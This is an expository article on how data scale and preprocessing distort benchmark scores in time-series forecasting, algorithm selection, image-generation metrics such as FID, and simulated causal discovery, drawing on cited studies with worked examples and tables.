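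GIFT-Eval is a standard benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, which learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. It has 97 configurations, each a combination of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast length. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) originally used percentage errors and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. Both were divided by the seasonal naive forecast's score. The paper also averaged each model's CRPS rank over the configurations so that no single dataset could skew the result.

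The GIFT-Eval leaderboard later switched to MASE and a geometric mean. *t0* (2026), which introduces a pretrained model, describes the procedure. The evaluator scales the errors on each series by that series' past values, divides the result by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same configuration, and takes the geometric mean over all 97 configurations. The t0-alpha model scores 0.724, and the seasonal naive forecast scores 1 by construction. *This Time is Different* (2025) also divides the errors twice for BOOM, a benchmark of monitoring data from computer systems.

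A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. It suits ratios because changing the baseline multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. An arithmetic mean can change the ranking. Suppose one model has errors of 1 and 4 on two tasks and another has errors of 2 and 2. With the first model as the baseline, the second model's error ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the second model looks worse. With the second as the baseline, the first model's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the first looks worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Shchur and colleagues add that the ranking is only sure to stay the same if no ratios are clipped, and they clip those below 0.01 or above 100.

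The GIFT-Eval changelog records a correction to the naive forecasts' scores in July 2025. Most ranks stayed the same, and a few models near the bottom moved by one or two places.

Other choices affect the models' ranking more. In Aksu and colleagues' results for transport data, N-BEATS had the lowest percentage error, Moirai-Base the lowest CRPS, and TFT the best average rank on CRPS. The last two results both use CRPS and differ only in how the evaluators combined the scores, though Moirai-Base's lead over TFT on CRPS was small (0.478 against 0.485).

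Squared and absolute errors can also produce different rankings when scale has no effect. *QuitoBench* (2026) ranked models separately on each of 232,200 forecasting instances, so series with large values could not dominate. The same model came first on both measures in only 54.4% of instances, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

Ranks remove the unit, but the comparison of two methods then depends on which others are included. In an example from *Absolute Ranking* (Jing and Liu, 2024), optimisation algorithm A beats B by a wide margin on 100 problems and loses narrowly on 400. With one other algorithm, which always comes last, B leads with an average rank of 1.2 to A's 1.8. Adding 97 algorithms that fall between A and B on the 100 problems and beat both on the 400 changes the average ranks to 79.4 for A and 98.2 for B, so A leads.

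Shchur and colleagues report a "win rate", the chance that a model beats a random rival on a random task. It puts models in the same order as average rank, so they also report a skill score, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the error ratios. On MASE, the model TabPFN-TS comes sixth by win rate and fourth by skill score.

Large series still dominate the weighted quantile loss (WQL), a widely used metric for quantile forecasts, such as the value that sales should stay below with 90% probability. WQL adds up the losses over all series and divides by the total size of the true values. If the only quantile is the median, the sum is the total absolute error. In the example with series A and B, Model 1 then wins with an error of 10.5 per time step against 11.1, because dividing both errors by the same total doesn't change their order. Shchur and colleagues prefer a version that scales each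 series separately, as MASE does.

### When standardising the series changes the order

Even when the metric is scale-free, a model's forecasts can depend on the scale of its input. Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, combined 11 forecasting methods with 16 ways of preprocessing about 29,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition. They converted every forecast back to the original units before computing MASE. One preprocessing step was differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one.

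| Method | MASE, raw series | MASE, standardised | MASE, differenced and standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS (classical statistics) | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.34 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | 2.77 | 2.66 | 3.04 |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.16 |
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| Simple neural network | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 |
| Informer (transformer) | 106.75 | 5.51 | 2.25 |

XGBoost narrowly beats PatchTST on the raw series but clearly loses to it after standardisation. Linear regression is unaffected, as expected from the algebra of least squares. XGBoost's decline is more surprising because input scale barely affects trees, but standardisation also rescales the target values, and the effect of some XGBoost settings can depend on their scale.

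PatchTST changes little because it normalises its input internally. Galindo Padilha and colleagues argue that benchmarks with minimal preprocessing favour such models over those that need the data prepared beforehand. When they chose the best of the 16 pipelines for every series and method, the three methods with the worst average ranks on standardised data became the three best. Picking each pipeline in hindsight makes this comparison generous, especially to methods whose results vary a lot. They also kept the methods' other settings fixed. Still, the table shows several changes of order without relying on hindsight.

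### Predicting scale instead of difficulty

An error in raw units can also mislead when it is what a model has to predict. In algorithm selection, researchers use a model to choose the algorithm that will best solve an optimisation problem. They often train it to predict each algorithm's "target precision", the gap between the best value the algorithm finds and the true optimum. Multiplying the problem's values by 1,000 multiplies the gap by 1,000, even if the algorithm searches in the same way.

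Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, ran five optimisation algorithms on 24 classes of problem, with 15 problems in each. They measured each problem's scale as the difference between its largest and smallest sampled values. A random forest predicted each algorithm's target precision from this number alone, while the baseline always predicted the average precision in the training data. Each test used a problem class that was absent from training.

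The random forest's MSE was an order of magnitude lower than the baseline's. Petelin and Cenikj then used the same predictions to rank the five algorithms on each problem and counted how many pairs were in the wrong order. They also tested two predictors trained directly on ranks, one with the scale feature and one without. All four predictors performed about the same, with no statistically significant difference.

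The forest was in effect a scale-only baseline. It had learned that problems with large values leave large gaps, which lowers the MSE but helps little in choosing an algorithm. The 24 test splits are too few to rule out small differences in ranking ability, but the large improvement in MSE brought no comparable improvement in selection.

Although nobody would use this feature alone in practice, Petelin and Cenikj note that many standard descriptions of optimisation problems also contain information about scale, so published predictors may benefit from it without anyone noticing. They recommend judging predictors by how well they choose or rank algorithms. If someone reports errors in target precision, the baseline should also use the scale.

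### Forecasts that follow the unit

A pretrained forecasting model may receive rainfall in millimetres and national income in billions. Such a model f should be equivariant to a change of unit, meaning that f(cx) = c f(x) for any past values x and any positive c.

Developers can make a model equivariant by normalising the input and reversing the step afterwards, as the popular method RevIN does. The software standardises the context to z = (y − a)/b, where a and b are the context's mean and standard deviation. The network returns a forecast ẑ, which the software converts back with ŷ = bẑ + a. If the series is multiplied by a positive constant c, a and b are also multiplied by c, so z stays the same. The network then returns the same ẑ, and the final forecast is cbẑ + ca = cŷ. With an equivariant model, MASE is therefore the same in every unit, but MSE is still multiplied by c².

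The equivariance is only approximate if the software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, for example by dividing by √(b² + 0.00001) instead of b. The constant makes no practical difference if b is 10, but if b is 0.001, the divisor is about 0.0033, more than three times too large, so the network receives a flattened series.

### Training losses weighted by scale

Normalising the input does not settle how much each series counts during training. That depends on whether the developer computes the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, before or after converting the forecast back. Since y = bz + a and ŷ = bẑ + a, the error in original units is

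y − ŷ = b(z − ẑ).

A squared loss in original units is therefore b² times the loss on the normalised values. Its gradient, which determines how far training adjusts the network, is scaled by the same factor. For absolute and quantile losses, the factor is b. If two series are identical after normalisation but have standard deviations of 1 and 10, the second counts 100 times as much under squared loss.

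Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) derive this factor in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* and propose computing the loss on the normalised values, which usually means changing one line of code. They prove that multiplying any of the training series by positive constants then leaves every gradient, and so training itself, unchanged. The proof requires the same starting weights and order of examples, and a scaling method without the small added constant.

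Stepka and colleagues surveyed 24 pretrained models and found only nine papers that stated clearly whether the loss was computed in the original units or on normalised values. Using further clues and released code, they could classify 21 models, 14 as using the original units and seven as using normalised values. Fewer than 14 are affected by the units, because Lag-Llama and the first Moirai use losses whose gradient is the same either way, and YingLong and Timer-S1 divide the loss by the average size of the true values, which cancels the unit.

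The first experiment trained a small transformer on three sine waves with standard deviations in the ratio 1 : √10 : 10. With the loss in original units, the network learned the largest wave 50 times faster than the smallest. With normalised values, it learned all three at a similar pace. The gap also disappeared when the waves had equal amplitudes. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the gap to about tenfold.

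Stepka and colleagues tested the effect on eight real datasets, including electricity use, traffic and taxi trips. In each of 30 runs, repeated with five random seeds, they multiplied four of the datasets by 10. Across the runs, every dataset appeared equally often at both scales. When the loss was computed in original units, multiplying a dataset by 10 reduced its average normalised error during training by 26.8%. When the loss was computed on normalised values, the difference was below 0.002%. The two copies of a dataset differ only by a constant factor, so this is strong evidence that scale itself caused the reduction in error.

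They then pretrained four architectures twice each, changing only where they computed the loss and repeating every run with four seeds. The following MASE values are plain weighted averages over the short-term part of GIFT-Eval, so they are not comparable with the leaderboard's geometric means.

| Architecture | Loss in original units | Loss on normalised values | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.782 | 1.495 | −16.1% |
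| Moirai-2.0 | 1.676 | 1.547 | −7.7% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 2.687 | 2.162 | −19.5% |
| PatchTST | 2.813 | 1.902 | −32.4% |

Normalised losses gave a lower MASE in all 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark, so the direction of the effect is convincing. Its size is less certain. PatchTST accounts for much of the 18.8% average improvement on GIFT-Eval, and even with normalised losses, PatchTST and TimesFM-2.5 scored worse than the seasonal naive forecast (1.824). The models were also small, with at most 50 million parameters. The normalised and unnormalised versions used the same learning rate, so tuning each separately might narrow the gap.

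The gain was much smaller for five neural forecasters trained in the conventional way, with a separate model for each sampling frequency. MASE fell in 16 of 20 comparisons, by 1.9% on average. One plausible reason is that the series in these smaller collections differ less in scale than those in a pretraining corpus.

Which of the two losses looks better can depend on the metric. On M1, an older forecasting competition, the Chronos-2 version trained on normalised losses has a better MASE than the version trained on losses in original units (1.879 against 2.388) but a worse WQL (0.133 against 0.119). Moirai-2.0 shows the same reversal on M1 and M4. WQL and a training loss in original units both give large series more weight, which would explain the pattern. However, WQL also measures how well a model predicts the range of possible outcomes, and MASE does not, so the difference in weighting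 may not be the only cause. A company that pays for every unit of error could still reasonably choose the version with the worse MASE.

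## How resizing and compression change scores for generated images

A generated image, unlike a separated voice or a forecast, has no correct answer to compare it with. A picture of an imaginary face, for example, should not reproduce any particular photograph. Researchers therefore compare a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, usually using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower scores are better. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, call FID the "de facto arbiter" of image generation.

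### From two sets of images to one number

The software first resizes every image, real or generated, to 299 × 299 pixels. This is the input size of Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The software ignores the network's choice of class and takes 2,048 numbers, called features, from a layer near the end. It then computes the mean of the features over each set of images, and their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance for the real images, and μ̂ and Σ̂ those for the generated ones. Then

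FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The formula gives the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with these means and covariances.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)², where σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations. The second term therefore worsens the score of a generator whose images are right on average but too similar to each other.

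Resizing is part of the metric and happens after the generator has produced its images. If R is the resizing function and F is the network, the software compares F(R(x)) for real images x with F(R(y)) for generated images y. A different R can therefore change the score even if the generated images stay the same.

### Aliasing

When software shrinks an image, each new pixel replaces several old ones. The simplest method keeps one old pixel and ignores its neighbours, so detail too fine for the new image turns into false patterns, an effect called aliasing. The standard remedy is to apply a low-pass filter first, which blurs away the fine detail by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood.

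For example, we can shrink part of a long row of alternating black (0) and white (1) pixels to a third of its length.

| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original row | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Every third pixel, no filter | 1 0 1 0 |
| Every third pixel, after filtering | 0.56 0.44 0.56 0.44 |

Without the filter, the new row has black and white stripes three times as wide as the real ones. The filter gives five neighbouring pixels the weights 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The weighted sum is 1/9 + 3/9 + 1/9 = 0.56 around a white pixel and 0.44 around a black one, so the stripes become an almost even grey, as fine stripes do when seen from a distance.

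These weights come from bilinear interpolation, which gives each old pixel a weight of max(1 − |s|, 0), where s is its distance from the centre of the new pixel. Some libraries measure s in widths of a new pixel, which puts the nearest neighbours at s = 1/3 and the next at s = 2/3 and gives the five weights above. Others use the width of an old pixel, so the nearest neighbours are at s = 1 and get a weight of zero. Only the central pixel then counts, and the "bilinear" function gives the same result as no filter.

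In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found that the Python library PIL widens the filter as the image shrinks. The functions they tested from PyTorch, TensorFlow and OpenCV did not do so by default. TensorFlow had an option for it, but the FID software did not use it. Bicubic interpolation can also differ between libraries because its formula has a free parameter, commonly set to −0.5, −0.75 or −1.

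A fixed-size filter does more damage the more an image shrinks. When an image is reduced from 1,024 to 299 pixels on each side, each new pixel covers about 12 old ones, but a fixed-size bilinear filter uses at most four of them. Parmar and colleagues show a face photograph in which this makes the hair and glasses look noisy.

### One set of photographs, five resizing functions

Parmar and colleagues measured the effect on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs 1,024 pixels wide. They first compared the photographs with themselves, resizing one copy with PIL's bicubic function and the other with a different function, so any FID above zero came from the resizing alone. They also scored faces from the image generator StyleGAN2, either keeping PIL bicubic for the real photographs and changing the function only for the generated faces, or using the same function for both.

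| Resizing function | Real photographs against themselves | StyleGAN2, function changed for generated faces only | StyleGAN2, same function for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

Real photographs resized with PyTorch score worse (4.36) than faces generated by StyleGAN2 do under matched resizing (2.98). Filter width also affects the score much more than the filter's formula does, since the scores for PIL's bilinear and bicubic functions differ by only 0.64. Recent methods on FFHQ typically differed by less than 1 point.

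The mismatch in the third column can easily happen because research groups often publish the mean and covariance of the real images so that others don't have to compute them. Someone who downloads those numbers and resizes the generated images with another library gets a score that is several points too high.

Resizing both sets with the same function removes most of the effect, but aliased resizing still lowers the score from 2.98 to 2.75. On MetFaces, a small collection of faces from works of art, it lowers the score from 65.32 to 57.46. Parmar and colleagues conclude that proper filtering makes FID more sensitive to differences between real and generated images. This is plausible, because aliasing discards real detail and adds similar false patterns to both sets, but the lower scores alone don't prove it. The better argument for filtering is that it preserves more of the original image.

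Resizing can also change which version of a model scores best. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often keep the one with the lowest FID. Parmar and colleagues scored checkpoints of MUNIT, a model that turns pictures of horses into zebras, and several StyleGAN2 variants trained on only 2,000 faces. In both cases, the resizing function could change which one had the lowest FID. These images were 256 pixels wide, so the metric enlarged them, and the cause was probably the difference between bilinear and bicubic interpolation rather than aliasing. The horse-to-zebra benchmark also has only 140 real test images, so when two checkpoints have similar scores, their ranking may not be meaningful with either resizing function.

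### Shrinking the training images

Developers often shrink a dataset before training to save computing time. Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ to 256 pixels with four functions and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. They always used PIL bicubic when computing the final metric. The average FID was 4.82 for nearest-pixel shrinking, 5.08 for TensorFlow, 5.13 for PyTorch and 6.21 for PIL bicubic.

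The properly filtered data gave the worst score by more than a point, well beyond the variation between runs (at most 0.23). This doesn't mean it produced the worst generator, because each generator learned to imitate different images. Parmar and colleagues suggest that the filtered images are harder to imitate because they retain more detail. A developer who picked the preprocessing with the lowest FID would choose the training images with the most visible artefacts.

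### Compressing the images

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, more coarsely for fine detail. It also stores colour at a lower resolution. A quality setting from 0 to 100 controls the rounding, and PIL uses 75 by default.

Parmar and colleagues saved the real FFHQ photographs at 256 pixels as quality-75 JPEGs and compared them with lossless copies. The two sets look the same, but the FID between them was about 21, seven times the score of StyleGAN2. Compression raised FID less on larger images, because shrinking them afterwards removes some of the traces of compression. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, which ordinary image files require, changed FID by less than 0.01.

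*Wuerstchen* (2023), which introduces a text-to-image model, reports a similar test on 30,000 real images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. JPEG quality 95 gave an FID of 0.27, quality 90 gave 1.71, and quality 70 gave 10.47, which is in the range of the paper's results for actual generators. Making every image 10% brighter gave only 0.09, so FID can rise much more after a change that people barely notice than after a more visible one.

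Compression can also improve a score. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on LSUN Church, a set of church photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 75. Saving the generated images as JPEGs at quality 87 instead of losslessly lowered their FID from 4.00 to 3.48. On FFHQ, whose photographs are stored losslessly, compressing the generated images only made the score worse.

The improvement of 0.52 says nothing about better generation, because the generator and its outputs were the same in both cases. The training photographs contain traces of compression that StyleGAN2 reproduces only in part, and the JPEG software supplied some of the rest. FID correctly registered that the compressed outputs were more like the training files. But what they gained was a side effect of how someone once stored the photographs, and they lost some detail in the process. The best setting was 87 and not 75, presumably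 because the generator had already learned some of the traces. (Similar traces can help a detector tell real images from generated ones.)

*Learning Realistic Human Reposing using Cyclic Self-Supervision* (2021) found the same pattern in pictures of clothed people. FID rose when the generated and real images had different JPEG quality levels, and fell when both sets were more heavily compressed.

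Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of one generator, changing only the random seed, and the copies' FID scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3% of their average. Compressing the church images improved FID by 13%, about ten times as much. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different generators and datasets, but a gain that large would look like real progress in a results table.

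### A standard implementation

Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a free library that resizes real and generated images with the same properly filtered bicubic function. It includes precomputed statistics for common datasets, so researchers can avoid mixing libraries. It can also reproduce the two most popular older implementations almost exactly, so users can relate new scores to old ones. The FID code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.fid_arch* comes from clean-fid.

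The clean-fid leaderboard lists the same generators under old and new resizing:

| Generator and dataset | Original FID | clean-fid |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, configuration E, FFHQ (1,024 pixels) | 3.33 | 3.79 |
| StyleGAN2, configuration F, FFHQ (1,024 pixels) | 2.83 | 3.06 |
| StyleGAN2, MetFaces (1,024 pixels) | 57.36 | 65.74 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, MetFaces (1,024 pixels) | 18.18 | 19.60 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, AFHQ Wild (512 pixels) | 3.01 | 3.03 |
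| StyleGAN2 with mirrored images, a fifth of CIFAR-10 (32 pixels) | 23.01 | 29.49 |

The size of the change varies between generators, even on one dataset. On FFHQ, the score rises by 0.46 for configuration E and by 0.23 for configuration F, so the gap between them grows from 0.50 to 0.73. The CIFAR-10 score changes by more than a quarter. Aliasing can't be the reason, because the metric enlarges these small images rather than shrinking them.

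Changing the resizing method mostly leaves rankings unchanged. All eight methods on FFHQ at 256 pixels keep their order, and so do the six horse-to-zebra methods with both kinds of score. Two others, MUNIT and DRIT, change places, but clean-fid's developers had to retrain both and replaced JPEG files with lossless ones, so the resizing may not have caused the swap.

Comparing scores from the old and new resizing methods is riskier than using either method consistently. On FFHQ at 256 pixels, StyleGAN2 scores better than PA-GAN under both the old resizing (3.57 against 3.67, where lower is better) and the new (3.73 against 3.81). Comparing StyleGAN2's new score with PA-GAN's old one would wrongly rank PA-GAN first.

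clean-fid cannot repair images that someone has already damaged. If the reference photographs are JPEGs, a developer can still lower the score by compressing the outputs. Parmar and colleagues therefore recommend storing future datasets as lossless PNG files. The library also cannot undo poor resizing during the preparation of the training data.

Other choices can affect FID as much as resizing does. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports that one StyleGAN2 face generator had an FID of 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Replacing TensorFlow's copy of Inception-v3 with PyTorch's, which has different weights, lowered FID from 5.30 to 3.69. The clean-fid library prevents differences in weights by supplying its own copy of the network, but users still choose the number of images. According to *Rethinking FID Through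 the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026), the structure of the real dataset also affects which properties of generated images improve FID.

### Image metrics in 2025 and 2026

FID is still the standard measure, but research groups compute it with different software. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many use the evaluation code and reference statistics published with ADM, an image generator from 2021. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) and *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) both follow ADM's procedure. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) follows it for ImageNet but uses a different copy of Inception for CIFAR-10.

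Other pipelines differ more. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) still uses pytorch-fid, an older implementation, with bilinear resizing to keep its scores comparable with those in other papers. *Logical Guidance of Stochastic Interpolants* (2026) first resizes all images to 128 × 128 pixels with bilinear interpolation. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) uses a third package, torch-fidelity, with reference statistics from several other projects. Nobody had released statistics for two groups of models, so the study rebuilt them from the training images, following an earlier project's preparation code. Such careful matching of reference statistics is necessary whenever a paper compares its own scores with published ones.

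Aliasing in the metric matters less on the most common ImageNet benchmark, because its images are 256 pixels wide and the software enlarges them. It still matters for high-resolution generators. *RectifiedHR* (2025) calls shrinking their images to 299 pixels "not ideal" and also scores ten random 1,024-pixel crops from each image. This keeps more detail from very large images, but the software still shrinks the crops by the same factor as the FFHQ photographs.

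Some researchers want to replace the Inception network. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues asked more than 1,000 people to tell real images from the outputs of 41 generators. Diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, fooled people most often, yet many had worse FIDs than older kinds of generator. FD-DINOv2, which computes the same distance using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, agreed much better with people's judgments.

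*GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) uses FD-DINOv2 as the main metric for a new benchmark of 100 million training images, partly because several generators now have a lower FID on ImageNet than real photographs left out of the reference set. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports FD-DINOv2, FID and CMMD, another measure of the distance between two sets of images. Papers on text-to-image models often add scores for single images. *SD3.5-Flash* (2025), for example, reports ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image fits its prompt.

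These newer metrics also depend on preprocessing. Parmar and colleagues warned that resizing and compression would affect any metric, "present or future", that derives statistics from the processed images. Chandrasegaran and colleagues specify a central crop followed by resizing with PIL's bicubic function, and note that popular libraries use different bicubic formulas. *Rethinking Prediction Horizons* (2026) gave Inception and DINOv2 the same pixel values, but each network's software then resized and normalised them differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resizing.

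Nobody appears to have repeated the five-function comparison for FD-DINOv2, CMMD or ImageReward, so the size of the effect on these metrics is unknown. For FD-DINOv2, the effect would matter more for better generators. On GPIC, Chandrasegaran and colleagues' generator scores 76.25, while 50,000 real images score 7.44 against the full test set. A shift of a few points would hardly matter for that generator, but it could change the ranking of generators that score close to real images.

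## How the variance of simulated data gives away causal structure

A causal discovery algorithm takes data and produces a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, for example from rainfall to soil moisture and from soil moisture to crop yield. Most methods assume that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, which makes the graph a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

Scoring an algorithm requires the true graph, which researchers rarely know for real data, so they mostly use simulations. They usually simulate data with an additive noise model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus its own random noise. In the linear version, the function is a weighted sum of the causes. A researcher draws a random graph and random weights, generates data from them, and compares the algorithm's arrows with the true ones. One common score is F1, which combines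 the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. Another is the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph.

Rescaling the data directly changes squared forecast errors, but it cannot directly change either of these scores, because they have no units. However, the scale of simulated data reveals much of the causal structure that a method is supposed to find.

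### Why variance grows along the arrows

In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ where X₁ has variance 1 and each later variable equals the previous one plus independent noise with variance 1, the variance increases by 1 at each step because variances of independent quantities add. The four variables therefore have variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and sorting the columns by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

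With a weight w on the arrow, the rule becomes

Var(X_{j+1}) = w² Var(X_j) + Var(N_{j+1}),

where N_{j+1} is the noise. The variance can only shrink if w is between −1 and 1 and the noise is too weak to make up the loss. Many simulations draw the size of each weight evenly between 0.5 and 2, with a random sign. Two thirds of the weights are then larger than 1, and w² averages 1.75. If every noise has variance 1, the expected variance along a chain rises from 1 to about 37 in five steps.

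*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) introduced a measure of this pattern called varsortability, the fraction of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. The chain above has six directed paths, including indirect ones such as X₁ to X₄, and all six lead to a higher variance, so its varsortability is 1. A value of 0.5 means that sorting by variance does no better than guessing, and 0 means that variance always falls from cause to effect.

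### An arrow that flips with the units

Many algorithms predict each variable from its direct causes in a candidate graph, add up the mean squared errors, and choose the graph with the smallest total. For a variable without causes in the graph, the best prediction is its average, so its error is its variance.

Suppose A has variance 1 and B = A + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Then B has variance 2. Knowing either variable halves the variance of the other, whatever the units.

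| | Error of A → B | Error of B → A | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2.0 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B |
| A multiplied by 3 | 9 + 1 = 10.0 | 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 | B → A |
| Both standardised | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Tie |

Multiplying A by 3, as a conversion from yards to feet would, reverses the inferred arrow. Let ρ be the correlation between A and B. The squared error of A → B is Var(A) + (1 − ρ²)Var(B), and that of B → A is Var(B) + (1 − ρ²)Var(A). The first minus the second is ρ²[Var(A) − Var(B)], so with two variables the squared error is always lower for the arrow from the smaller variance to the larger one.

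### Sorting as a rival to the leading algorithms

Reisach and colleagues tested how much published results depend on this pattern. They simulated data from random graphs with 10, 30 or 50 variables, drawing 1,000 samples from each and using weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value and several kinds of noise. These settings closely followed those that other researchers had used when introducing the algorithms. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in every setting.

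The sortnregress baseline sorts the variables by increasing variance, then uses the lasso to predict each variable from all those before it. The lasso is a form of regression that sets weak weights to exactly zero, and each remaining weight becomes an arrow from the predictor to the variable it predicts. The sorting step is a scale-only baseline because it uses only variances to decide which way the arrows can point.

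On the raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV, two prominent algorithms that had been very accurate on such simulations. Both algorithms gradually adjust the weights of all possible arrows together to reduce an error based on squared differences. When Reisach and colleagues standardised the same data, both did far worse, and so did a simple greedy search for the graph with the smallest squared error. Sortnregress did no better than a random order, because standardising sets every variance to 1.

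The pattern also appears in nonlinear models. On one set of nonlinear simulations, Reisach and colleagues sorted the variables by variance and drew an arrow from each variable to every later one. An average of 7.7 intervention effects inferred from this graph would be wrong, compared with 27.9 for a random order.

Scale also influenced the 2019 Causality 4 Climate competition, where the size of regression coefficients on the raw data indicated which causal links existed. The winning team used this effect, and ordinary regression methods beat dedicated causal discovery algorithms.

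Variance may reveal less about causal order in real data. Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability of only 0.57 in measurements of signalling proteins in cells, for which biologists have an agreed causal graph. The algorithms' ranking on this data did not follow the consistent pattern seen in the simulations.

### DYNOTEARS on time series

The effect also appears in a time-series benchmark. *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, November 2026) scored eight algorithms on nine simulated graphs with four to eight variables. In a time series, an arrow can connect two variables at the same time step or lead from an earlier step to a later one. Time order fixes the direction of the second kind, so sorting by variance can help only with arrows within a time step. The varsortability of those arrows averaged 0.93.

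DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series, dominated the linear simulations with raw data.

| | F1, raw data | F1, standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sortnregress | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Same regression, random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DYNOTEARS' lead over the best competing algorithm | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Standardising did not change the scores of three algorithms that don't depend on scale. Tuning DYNOTEARS again for standardised data raised its score by less than 0.01, so poorly chosen settings don't explain the drop. The loss was larger on series with a seasonal pattern, where F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.46. The loss disappeared when the simulation added a trend to each series, because the trend adds variance unrelated to the graph.

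Ferdous and Gani describe the effect as bounded, since it can reach only one to three arrows per graph and the standardised scores remain well above chance. This is less reassuring given that the random-order baseline scores 0.79, largely because the direction of time is known, and DYNOTEARS beats it by only 0.03 on standardised data. The benchmark is also small, because Ferdous and Gani drew the weights once for each graph and varied only the noise, so the averages cover just nine sets of weights.

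### Why NOTEARS fails on standardised data

Reisach and colleagues suspect that the cause is how NOTEARS searches. It starts from a graph without arrows, where a variable with a large variance also has a large error. An arrow into that variable can reduce the total error most, so the arrow's weight tends to grow fastest. NOTEARS does not allow cycles, so it cannot keep both A → B and B → A. It usually keeps the arrow into the variable with the larger variance, and in simulated data that arrow usually points in the true causal direction.

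This explanation also implies that GOLEM-NV, a variant of GOLEM-EV that allows the noise variance to differ between variables, should do badly on raw data and better after standardisation, and it did. Its formula divides each variable's gradient by that variable's current error. Early in the search, this favours arrows into variables with small variances, which is usually the wrong direction. Reisach and colleagues still only conjecture that the first few steps decide the outcome.

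Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute this account. Their first argument is a counterexample with three variables:

P = noise with variance 0.5,
Q = P/2 + noise with variance 1,
R = P + Q/2 + noise with variance 0.5.

The variances are 0.5, 1.125 and 1.53, so varsortability is 1 and sorting by variance gives the right order. The squared error of the true graph is the sum of the three noise variances, 2.00. If we reverse the arrow between Q and R, the error is 0.5 for P, 0.75 for R and 0.67 for Q, or 1.92 in total, so the wrong graph scores better. In 100 simulations with a million samples each, NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and an exhaustive search all chose the wrong graph. Ng and colleagues prove that such failures occur over a range of weights and noise variances, and that the squared error can pick out the true graph when varsortability is low.

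High varsortability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the squared error to work. The counterexample is not a typical simulation, so it does not refute the claim that varsortability drives the results in typical ones.

They also propose a second cause. Earlier theory guarantees that, given enough data, the true graph has the smallest squared error if all the noises have the same variance. Standardising makes the noise variances unequal because it divides each variable, including its noise, by a different number. In the chain X₁ to X₄, the noise variances all start at 1 and become 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. Ng and colleagues simulated larger graphs and computed the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest after standardisation. For one kind of 50-variable graph in Reisach and colleagues' study, the ratio averaged about 2,079. A method that assumes equal noise variances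 would be expected to fail on such data.

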